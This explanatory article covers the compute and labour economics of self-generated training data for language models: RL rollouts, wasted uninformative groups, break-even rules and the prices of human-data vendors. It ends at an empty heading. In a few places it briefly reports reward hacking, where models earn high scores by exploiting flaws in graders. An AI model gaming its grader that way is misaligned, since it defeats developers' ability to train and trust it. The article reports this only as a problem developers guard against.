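# The compute cost of self-generated training data and the economic pressure to automate AI development

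## What is self-generated training data?

Self-generated training data is text, code or recorded behaviour that an AI model produces and its developer then uses to train the same model or a later version of it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it alongside data that people write. Generating it takes compute, meaning running time on specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), rather than paid hours of human work, and part of that compute produces output that the developer throws away.

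To get training data from a hard mathematics problem, a developer can pay one expert to write the problem and solve it step by step, and a second to check the result. It can also take a problem with a known answer, have a partly trained model attempt it many times, and run a program that deletes every attempt with the wrong final answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the second method for its R1 model, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It sampled several answers to each question and kept the correct ones, which left about 600,000 worked examples of reasoning. Making these and about 200,000 other examples took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is just over one cent per example, while a single training task from a specialist vendor typically costs between $200 and $2,000. But the one-cent figure understates the real cost because it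 excludes the labour of writing the questions and the much larger cost of the compute used to train the model that answered them.

### Where people supply the data

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Most of this text comes from web pages, books and program code that people wrote for other readers, which the developer collects and filters.

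All training after pretraining is called post-training. One part of it is supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning on examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to reproduce the response. Traditionally, a person writes every response, which is slow. DeepSeek's researchers also say that human answers often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to see to learn them.

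The other main part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The vocabulary is not fully standard, but Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, give useful definitions. A task combines a prompt, which sets a goal, with a grader, which is a test, program or model that decides whether an attempt met the goal. The environment is the software in which the model acts. In one of their examples, the environment is a code repository with tools for editing it, the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests. A rollout is a complete attempt, and a model's pass rate on a task is the share of its rollouts that succeed.

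DeepSeek's algorithm shows how scores become training. For each question the model produces 16 rollouts. In mathematics a rollout earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not (a separate reward for correct formatting can be ignored here). The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each rollout:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

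If 4 of the 16 rollouts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the passing rollouts and away from the failing ones. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The GPU time spent on those 16 rollouts is then wasted compute, meaning compute spent on generated data or rollouts that teach a model nothing or teach it something wrong.

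In RL, then, nobody has to write the response. Somebody still has to supply the question and a way to recognise a correct answer.

### Distillation, self-generated text and rollouts

Synthetic data is training data that comes from a model rather than a person, and the term covers practices with quite different economics.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) mentions the example of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford University. Its developers used a model to generate new prompts but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Distillation is cheap because someone else has already paid to create the ability being copied. For the same reason, it is of limited use to a developer whose model is already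 the strongest available.

A developer can also generate examples with a model, filter them, and fine-tune the same model on those that remain. This is self-generated data in the literal sense, and it doesn't require a stronger teacher model. Filtering is very important because training a model on its own unfiltered output mostly reinforces what it already does.

Rollouts in RL are self-generated data. The model being trained (or a version of it from a few steps earlier) generates every attempt, and the training signal comes from those attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1, trained on roughly 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each).

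The same data can fall under more than one of these headings. DeepSeek used an intermediate version of R1 to generate 600,000 reasoning examples, which were self-generated data when it trained R1 on them. It then used the full set of 800,000 examples, including these 600,000, for distillation by fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Barber and Denain found a similar overlap at other developers, which collect successful RL rollouts and reuse them as fine-tuning examples.

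### How models took over human jobs, 2017 to 2025

The methods below are older ones that current systems combine and extend. They appear in order because each one removed a particular piece of human work and left other pieces in place.

AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, was the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. It first learned from thousands of games between human players. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presented a successor that skipped this step and learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. At each position, the program used its neural network to guide a search through possible future moves, which usually found stronger moves than the network alone. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner, and the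 improved network was used in the next round of games.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported generating 4.9 million games of self-play in about three days. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on human expert moves. It was better at predicting what human professionals would play, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of starting training. Their stated motive was partly economic, since expert data is "often expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable". Self-play needed no human opponents or game records because the rules of Go determine the winner without error and with almost no computation. Very few language tasks can be graded this way.

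*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used known answers to train a language model to reason in steps before answering, which normally required people to write out thousands of worked solutions. The researchers gave GPT-J, a small open model, ten worked examples and had it write a solution for each question in a training set. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle using the improved model to write new solutions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

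The filter in STaR works like RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, since the model trains only on its successes. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it never solves, a limitation that persists in the field. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for a solution that led to it, and then deleting the hint from the training example. The filter also lets some bad reasoning through because it checks only the final answer, and a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. People still supplied all the questions and answers.

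In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the model write the instructions as well as the answers. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks. In each round, they showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight tasks, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and prompted it to write new ones. They then prompted it for matching inputs and answers. A program discarded instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. The process produced about 52,000 instructions, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on the resulting data raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human-written data, scored 40.8.

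Much of the generated data was flawed. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct, and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. The pipeline did not test whether answers were correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that flawed examples still helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. This is plausible, because before this training GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about teaching a model to follow instructions than about giving it new knowledge.

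Another human job was judging responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses and mark the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these choices and then grades responses during training. The method typically used tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the labels for harmlessness with a model's own judgments. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language and, for each pair of responses, asked a model which response better fitted a given principle. Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants rated this one as no more harmful than assistants trained on human labels, and often less harmful. The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness, though, and crowdworkers had written some of the prompts used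 to provoke harmful answers in earlier work. Writing a page of rules takes people much less work than labeling thousands of comparisons, but the results then depend heavily on those rules.

The last job on this list is providing the demonstrations themselves. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that used RL to improve its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising with more RL compute. OpenAI published few details, and *o1 a technical primer* cautions that nobody outside the company knows exactly how the model works. Therefore, o1 does not prove that human demonstrations had become unnecessary.

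DeepSeek's publication four months later is better evidence. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL without any human-written solutions, and its accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a model rewrote more examples in the same way, and annotators checked the results. The method also worked best where a simple program could grade the answers. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. For general requests, it used learned reward models and saw reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader without doing what the developer intended.

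### What remains human, and the four costs

People still choose what a model should become good at, design most of the tasks, and make sure that the graders measure the right thing. Models help with all of this, but people remain responsible for it. DeepSeek, for example, had a model write test cases for programming problems, then screened the tests against solutions already known to be right or wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees, speaking around the turn of 2026, named robustness against reward hacking as the first requirement of a good task, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to get there. Managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, and one researcher worried about contractors who quietly let a language model do the job. Demand for this kind of labour seems to be growing. A product head at the data vendor Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026),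 in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. This is a vendor's account of its own business, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

A developer that relies on self-generated data therefore pays four costs:

- **Generation** is the compute that a model uses to write its attempts. R1-Zero produced 16 per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to twice that.
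- **Checking** covers matching answers, running tests, or having another model judge. Simple checks need few GPUs, but DeepSeek found them slow enough that it scheduled them to run alongside the other work.
- **Training** is the compute that updates the model on whatever survives the check.
- **Human labour** goes into goals, tasks, graders and quality control.

Published figures rarely separate the costs of generating data, checking it and training on it. DeepSeek put the total for R1 at $294,000, of which $202,000 went on R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 on training R1 itself. The figures for the RL runs combine all three costs. DeepSeek's table counts only GPU hours, so it excludes annotators' wages.

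The rental price of a GPU may also be the wrong price to use. For a developer that is short of chips, the relevant figure is the opportunity cost of compute, which is what the chips would have earned in their best other use, such as serving customers. The balance between the first three costs and the fourth depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input (here compute) can replace another (here labour). A developer can respond to expensive experts by running more rollouts if the elasticity is high, but otherwise extra chips are of little use until people supply more or better tasks.

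## How much generated data is thrown away, and when is that worth paying for?

### The break-even rule

A developer that generates training data pays for every attempt but keeps only the good ones, so the price of a good example depends on how often attempts succeed. Let a be the compute cost of one attempt, c the cost of checking it, and p the success rate. The developer always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts again, so the expected number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs a + c. If h is the human cost of one good example, generation is cheaper when

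(a + c) / p < h

and the two methods break even at a success rate of (a + c) / h.

Suppose, for illustration, that a human-written example costs $500, a model's attempt costs $20, and checking the attempt costs $30. If 25% of attempts succeed, a good example costs $50 / 0.25 = $200, so the developer saves $300 per example even though it throws away three attempts out of four. At a 10% success rate, the two methods cost the same. At 5%, a generated example costs $1,000, and hiring a person is the better choice. Because checking costs more than generating here, halving the price of an attempt through cheaper chips would lower the break-even success rate only from 10% to 8%.

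*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for using models to solve problems rather than to make training data. The rule is to divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate and compare the result with a qualified expert's fee. The formula has no term for checking, which makes sense for benchmarks with an answer key but not for most new training data. The paper reports that the cost of a correct answer to hard quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. When attempts get cheaper, the break-even success rate falls by an amount that depends on the cost of checking, and a developer can afford to generate data for tasks that its model usually fails.

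The rule applies to one task at a time, and an average success rate for a whole collection can be badly misleading. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model succeeds 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% of the time on the other half, at $50 per attempt including the check. The easy examples cost $100 each and the hard ones $2,500, for an average of $1,300. Using the average success rate of 26% would give an estimate of only about $190. The developer would do much better to generate the easy half and pay people $500 per example for the hard half, which brings the average down to $300. Erol and colleagues account for this in their measure by taking the cheaper option for each problem. In practice, a developer has to use some attempts to find out which tasks are hard. If it gives up on those, it ends up with a dataset full of things its model could already do.

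Low success rates also make the kept data worse. If a grader accepts every good attempt and 5% of the bad ones, 100 attempts at a 50% success rate yield 50 good examples and 2.5 bad ones, so about 5% of the kept data is wrong. At a 10% success rate, the grader keeps 10 good examples and 4.5 bad ones, so 31% is wrong. A developer working on hard tasks therefore needs a stricter check as well as more attempts, which raises c as p falls.

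### Groups of rollouts that teach nothing

Fine-tuning on filtered examples discards failed attempts, but RL can use them because it compares attempts at the same task. According to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, fine-tuning needs a single good attempt, while RL needs several that differ enough to provide a learning signal.

In DeepSeek's algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a group with equal scores produces no update. Suppose a model passes a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of an uninformative group is therefore

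p^G + (1 − p)^G

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) treats this as the main algorithmic source of waste. The table shows how often it happens.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 92% | 73% | 53% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
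| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% | 0.1% |

These figures fit what practitioners told Barber and Denain. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts is informative about three times in four, compared with about one time in four at 0.5%. A task that the model never passes may be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of those at 0% become learnable after a while.

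Interviewees also described dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. The formula does not explain that limit, because a group of 16 rollouts is almost always informative at 70%. Developers presumably drop these tasks because the model has little left to learn from them and would learn more from the same number of rollouts on harder ones.

Larger groups help less than one might conclude from the table, because they produce no additional successes, which are scarce when a task is hard. If a developer generates 1,600 rollouts on tasks with a 2% pass rate, an average of 32 succeed, however they are grouped. In groups of 16, about 28 of the 100 groups are informative. In groups of 64, about 18 of the 25 are, and more of the failures are used as comparisons.

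A developer could instead keep sampling one task until it has at least one pass and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of rollouts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 rollouts at a 50% pass rate, about 50 at 2%, and about 200 at 0.5%. It is about 20 at 95%, so a task that has become too easy can also waste a lot of compute.

### How much of the time goes on rollouts

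Uninformative groups matter because generating rollouts takes up roughly half to nine tenths of the time for an RL training step, according to recent measurements. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning. They also cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85%, and over 90% for very long outputs. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four RL algorithms for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 64% for a model with 7 billion. The share varies mainly with output length, because a model writes a rollout one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel when it trains on them.

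These are mostly small open models, and frontier companies rarely publish such figures. But it is fairly clear that the share rises as tasks get harder, since harder tasks need longer rollouts. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70% with a limit of 16,000 tokens and predicts that it will rise for agents that work over many steps.

Not all generation time is useful work, because some chips sit idle while others finish. In one training step with Llama 3.1 8B, *EfficientRollout* reports that 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds, so a handful of long answers held up the update for three quarters of the generation time. Developers can avoid much of this delay by letting training start before every answer is complete. Gholipour and colleagues report that AReaL, a system that does this, raised throughput by a factor of 2.77. However,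 the model then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself, which weakens the training signal if the gap between versions grows too large.

Developers can also cut rollouts short. The DeepScaleR project capped answers at 8,000 tokens early in training, then raised the cap to 16,000 and later to 24,000. The run took about 3,800 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 if it had used the full length from the start. A more selective method, ESPO, stops a rollout when the model's own probabilities suggest that it has gone wrong. It saved more than 20% of tokens and reached 46.3% on AIME, while stopping rollouts at random at the same rate reached 42.4%, which suggests that choosing which rollouts to stop has a benefit beyond generating less. About 2.7% of the rollouts that ESPO stopped would have succeeded.

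### What developers save by dropping uninformative tasks

The standard remedy for uninformative groups is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025) by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The program generates 16 rollouts for each task, discards every group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, and continues with new tasks until the batch is full. The researchers had noticed that the share of tasks with a perfect score kept rising during training, which left less to learn from in each batch. Adding dynamic sampling to a model with 32 billion parameters raised its AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single change. They added it after several other changes, so the eight-point gain may not carry over to a different setup.

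Dynamic sampling still wastes compute on groups with equal scores, because the program has to generate a group before it can compare the scores. The researchers argue that this need not slow training, since a few very long answers largely determine how long generation takes anyway, and they report reaching the same score faster. But their headline comparison with DeepSeek's method measures progress in training steps, which leaves out part of the compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that these steps count updates to the model, and that the number of sampling rounds behind them can be about five times larger.

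Other results are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling with groups of eight answers. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that training went better without dynamic sampling. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a task and leave only inferior ones. That doesn't match the method in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops each group whole, so the two experiments may have tested somewhat different things.

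*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains a drawback more convincingly. On a hard task, nearly every correct rollout is in a mixed group, so dropping the uninformative groups hardly changes the average push towards correct answers. But most incorrect rollouts are in groups where every rollout failed and the push was zero, so dropping those groups makes the average push away from incorrect answers much stronger. The model then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has produced and learns less from the rare right ones.

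Later methods try to predict which tasks will be uninformative before generating anything. GRESO, for instance, uses each task's record of past scores. Gholipour and colleagues collected the reported savings:

| Method | How it chooses | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| GRESO | Each task's past scores | Up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts, with training 2.0 times faster |
| MoPPS | A running statistical estimate of difficulty | 75–79% fewer rollouts, with training 1.8 times faster |
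| VIGOR | A few trial rollouts per task | 2.3 times fewer rollouts to reach a target score in mathematics |
| KGPS | An estimate that allows for the model's improvement | 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling |
| POPO | Stored rollouts in place of uninformative groups | Similar results with about 30% of the rollouts that oversampling needs |

These savings are large, but total training time falls proportionally less than the number of rollouts because the rest of the training loop still has to run. If rollouts took 65% of the time and a method removed 83% of them, training would be about 2.2 times faster rather than six times. This estimate assumes that generation time is proportional to the number of rollouts, which *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found to be roughly true once batches were large enough.

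The figures also come from separate experiments on different models and tasks, so they do not show which method is best. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have reported figures for both how much faster the system ran and how much less data it needed. Filtering also changes which tasks the model trains on. A program that permanently removes an easy task cannot detect whether the model later forgets how to do it, so several methods return to old tasks from time to time.

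In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused good tasks: they stored those with pass rates near 50% and had the model attempt them again with fresh rollouts. Accuracy rose faster at first on two families of models. They also warn that Qwen2.5-Math, a popular test model, can improve even when the rewards are spurious, so results from it alone are a poor basis for claims about any of these methods.

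### How much can one rollout teach?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that even a perfectly chosen rollout may carry little information. A rollout that ends in success or failure gives a model at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

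Pretraining gives feedback on every token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A stretch of 10,000 tokens then provides about 30,000 bits, while an RL rollout of the same length provides at most one bit. Ord guesses that a long software task may take around a million tokens. Pretraining on that many tokens would provide about three million times as many bits as the rollout.

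The limit of one bit applies only when the pass rate is 50%. At other pass rates, the average information in a result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 0.81 bits at a 25% pass rate, 0.14 at 2%, and 0.05 at 0.5%. Ord mentions this in a footnote, and *bits per sample*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, makes it a main point: RL gets few results for its computation, and for most of training each result also carries little information.

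Some researchers object that a rare success is worth far more than one bit. This is true, but it doesn't change the ceiling, because the formula already takes the surprise into account. In a reply to this line of argument, collected in *sft v rl* (2025), Rishabh Agarwal says that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right about the individual success, which carries about 20 bits. But the model would need a million attempts on average to find it, and the average over all those attempts is about 0.00002 bits per attempt.

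Ord himself raises a better objection, which is that bits differ in value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much this can matter. Its 5.3 million rollouts could supply at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Yet its AIME accuracy rose by more than 60 points, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a rise from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems. This is probably because the pretrained model could already solve some of these problems some of the time, so it needed relatively little information to learn which of its existing approaches to use more often.

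So the ceiling is real, but it does not reliably predict how much a model will improve on the tasks it practises. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the same puzzle. Its writer at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but then could not reconcile it with RL's continued success. Ord suggests that the limit instead reduces breadth, so that RL can make a model very good at the things it trains on but will produce fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere than pretraining did. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it has only modest support so far. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well to other skills.

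Developers can also raise the ceiling by giving more detailed scores. If a programming task has ten tests and the grader reports how many passed, there are eleven possible scores, which carry at most 3.5 bits. That is a very small improvement next to 30,000. Ord notes that a reward with 32 binary digits could carry 32 bits in theory, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

Partial credit probably helps more by making uninformative groups usable. If all 16 attempts at the programming task fail, but some pass eight tests and others only three, GRPO can use the difference between them. GRPO can also go wrong here, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the attempts differ only trivially, the division magnifies that difference to the same size as the difference between success and failure.

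To close the gap with pretraining, the amount of feedback would have to grow with the length of the rollout. Susan Zhang makes this point in *sft v rl* and argues that the limit of one bit per attempt comes from scoring only the final result, not from RL in general. In on-policy distillation, for example, the model writes the rollouts and a teacher model supplies a signal for every token. Like any distillation, this requires a suitable teacher. Another approach is to train a reward model to grade each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* says DeepSeek decided against this for reasoning tasks because learned reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs and retraining them would have used more compute. When DeepSeek did use a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. Denser feedback reduces the number of rollouts a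 model needs, but it can increase the share of rollouts that teach the model something wrong.

### What one documented run cost

DeepSeek's published figures can be used to estimate the cost of a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the R1-Zero run used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. The run accounted for 101,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours and $202,000 of its $294,000 cost.

The run cost $202,000 and produced 5.3 million rollouts, so each rollout cost just under 4 cents, including the grading and the training that followed. A group of 16 cost about 61 cents. If a task had a 2% pass rate, 72% of its groups would be uninformative, and DeepSeek would pay about $2.20 for each informative group. At a 0.5% pass rate, it would pay about $7.90. These amounts are tiny compared with an expert's fee for solving a hard problem, so DeepSeek could waste most of its rollouts on a difficult task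 and still spend less on compute than it would on an expert.

The cost of compute stops being negligible when tasks are long. If cost rose in proportion to length, a rollout 100 times as long would cost nearly $4, and each success at a 2% pass rate would cost about $190. These figures exclude the cost of running the environment or a more elaborate check. At this scale, a developer can spend more on compute for a task than it paid for the task itself.

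The $294,000 is also a low estimate of what R1 cost to develop. It counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used a different type of GPU. It also has no separate entry for evaluation, which can take substantial compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that evaluation took between 10% and 20% of the compute used to develop the 7-billion-parameter version of that open model.

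The same developers later extended the RL run of their larger model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its AIME scores rose by about 4 to 6 points, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose by about 20. They stopped because they ran out of compute, although performance had not levelled off. When a developer is short of compute, each wasted rollout uses compute that could have produced a useful one.

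## What does human-made training data cost?

In the break-even rule, h is the cost of having people make one good example. It can be a few dollars or $20,000, depending mostly on how long an expert needs to make the example and how much software has to come with it.

### Prices by type

The simplest kind of human-made training data is a preference label, which marks the better of two answers. Vendors pay workers by the hour to make these labels. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, pays around $30 an hour on its Data Annotation platform, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025). At that rate, a comparison that takes five minutes costs $2.50 in wages. If the vendor keeps about a third of what it charges, which is typical, the developer pays just under $4.

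Expert-written problems take much longer. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a language model trainer who writes as circe, describes a friend's work on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The friend came up with a mathematics question that had a single final answer, and the model, which was told the answer, tried to write out the reasoning. He corrected the first wrong line and the model continued from there. After up to three or four corrections, the solution was usually sound. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but about half of the tasks involved reviewing other people's questions, which paid $25. If the model solved his question quickly, he earned nothing, so in effect the workers bore part of the cost of uninformative tasks.

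Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

Environments can add a lot to this. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies a total of at least several million dollars. A copy of a more complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks, and developers reuse it for later models. If the cost is spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 environment adds $1,000 to the price of each task, and a $20,000 website adds $67. Coding environments often contain just one task, but they are relatively cheap because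 the software already exists.

Vendors also sell records of real work. *AI 数据公司凶猛*, from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 (2026), reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions in an app, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of how someone did a piece of work. highload.tech's *Data-брокери на руїнах стартапів*, relaying a Forbes investigation, describes a market in the archives of closed companies. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, arranged about 100 such sales in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Archives that link a request in a project tracker to the code that resolved it cost more than ordinary documents, presumably because the link gives the buyer both a task and a worked solution.

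Vendors base the price of expert data on what the expert normally earns and how long the work takes, according to 硅星人, and may add the cost of writing the grading criteria, building the environment and finding errors. Some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than 100. The same article mentions that a developer might turn 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000 by generating synthetic versions in different forms. If the originals cost $300 each, the cost of human work would fall to $100 per training example, plus the compute for generating the new versions.

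### Who does the work

Early in the AI boom, vendors such as Scale AI mostly hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, was among the first to recruit highly skilled workers in the United States and pay them well. Its competitors now do the same. The people who write and grade tasks include doctors, lawyers, programmers and researchers with doctorates. circe's father signed up after hearing of an advertised rate of $80 an hour for people with a PhD.

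Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, or about 80 cents per person in the network. At an assumed $50 an hour, $4 million buys 80,000 hours, a full day's work for 10,000 people, so very few of the experts can be working at any one time.

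The hourly rates also leave out unpaid time and insecurity. circe's friend did two hours of onboarding and an hour-long webinar without pay. The platform later closed his account, citing a violation that it would not describe. Surge faces a lawsuit in California for allegedly failing to pay wages and misclassifying employees as independent contractors. If courts or competition for experts forced vendors to pay for all of this unpaid time, h would rise, and generated data would be cheaper even at somewhat lower success rates.

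### How large is the market?

The firmest recent figure comes from a financial document on Mercor that The Information obtained in July 2026. According to a summary in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. Its run rate in June (that month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $2 billion, but doubling the first-half revenue would give only about $1.2 billion a year. This gap is a good reason to be careful with run rates, which most vendors announce.

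Information on other vendors comes from company statements, press reports and outside estimates. Handshake's figure is an estimate by the research firm Sacra, in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, and micro1's comes from Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, covers AfterQuery. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, reports on a startup that sells real company records.

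| Vendor | Annual revenue or run rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Surge AI | about $1.2 billion | 2024 | 硅星人 |
| Handshake | about $1.1 billion | 2026 | Sacra |
| micro1 | $500 million | August 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| AfterQuery | $100 million | 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| OOAK | over $100 million | December 2026 | Dina |

These add up to about $5 billion, although the dates differ and Surge has probably grown since 2024. The list also omits Scale AI, Turing and dozens of smaller vendors. So when Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, the figure is plausible, even though he does not explain how he arrived at it. It excludes the data teams that developers run themselves. (He also expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030.)

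Vendors pass most of this money on to their workers. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. micro1 keeps $150–200 million of its $500 million. A developer that hires experts directly can save up to about a third of the price, minus the cost of recruiting and supervising them. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team partly for this reason.

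Vendor revenue is also becoming a less reliable measure of human labour. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries, which don't include contractors' pay. According to Inc. Russia, micro1's margins are rising as it moves towards automatically generated data, such as descriptions of videos. 硅星人 reports that some vendors sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement attached. Some developers have responded by measuring how much each purchase improves a model and blacklisting vendors whose data turns out to be poor.

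The best-known figure for environments alone dates from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The report does not establish what Anthropic actually spent. More recently, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that micro1, a vendor, plans to spend $1 billion on company data within twelve months. That is twice its August run rate, so the plan depends on rapid growth as well as on its lenders.

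### Did labelling cost more than compute?

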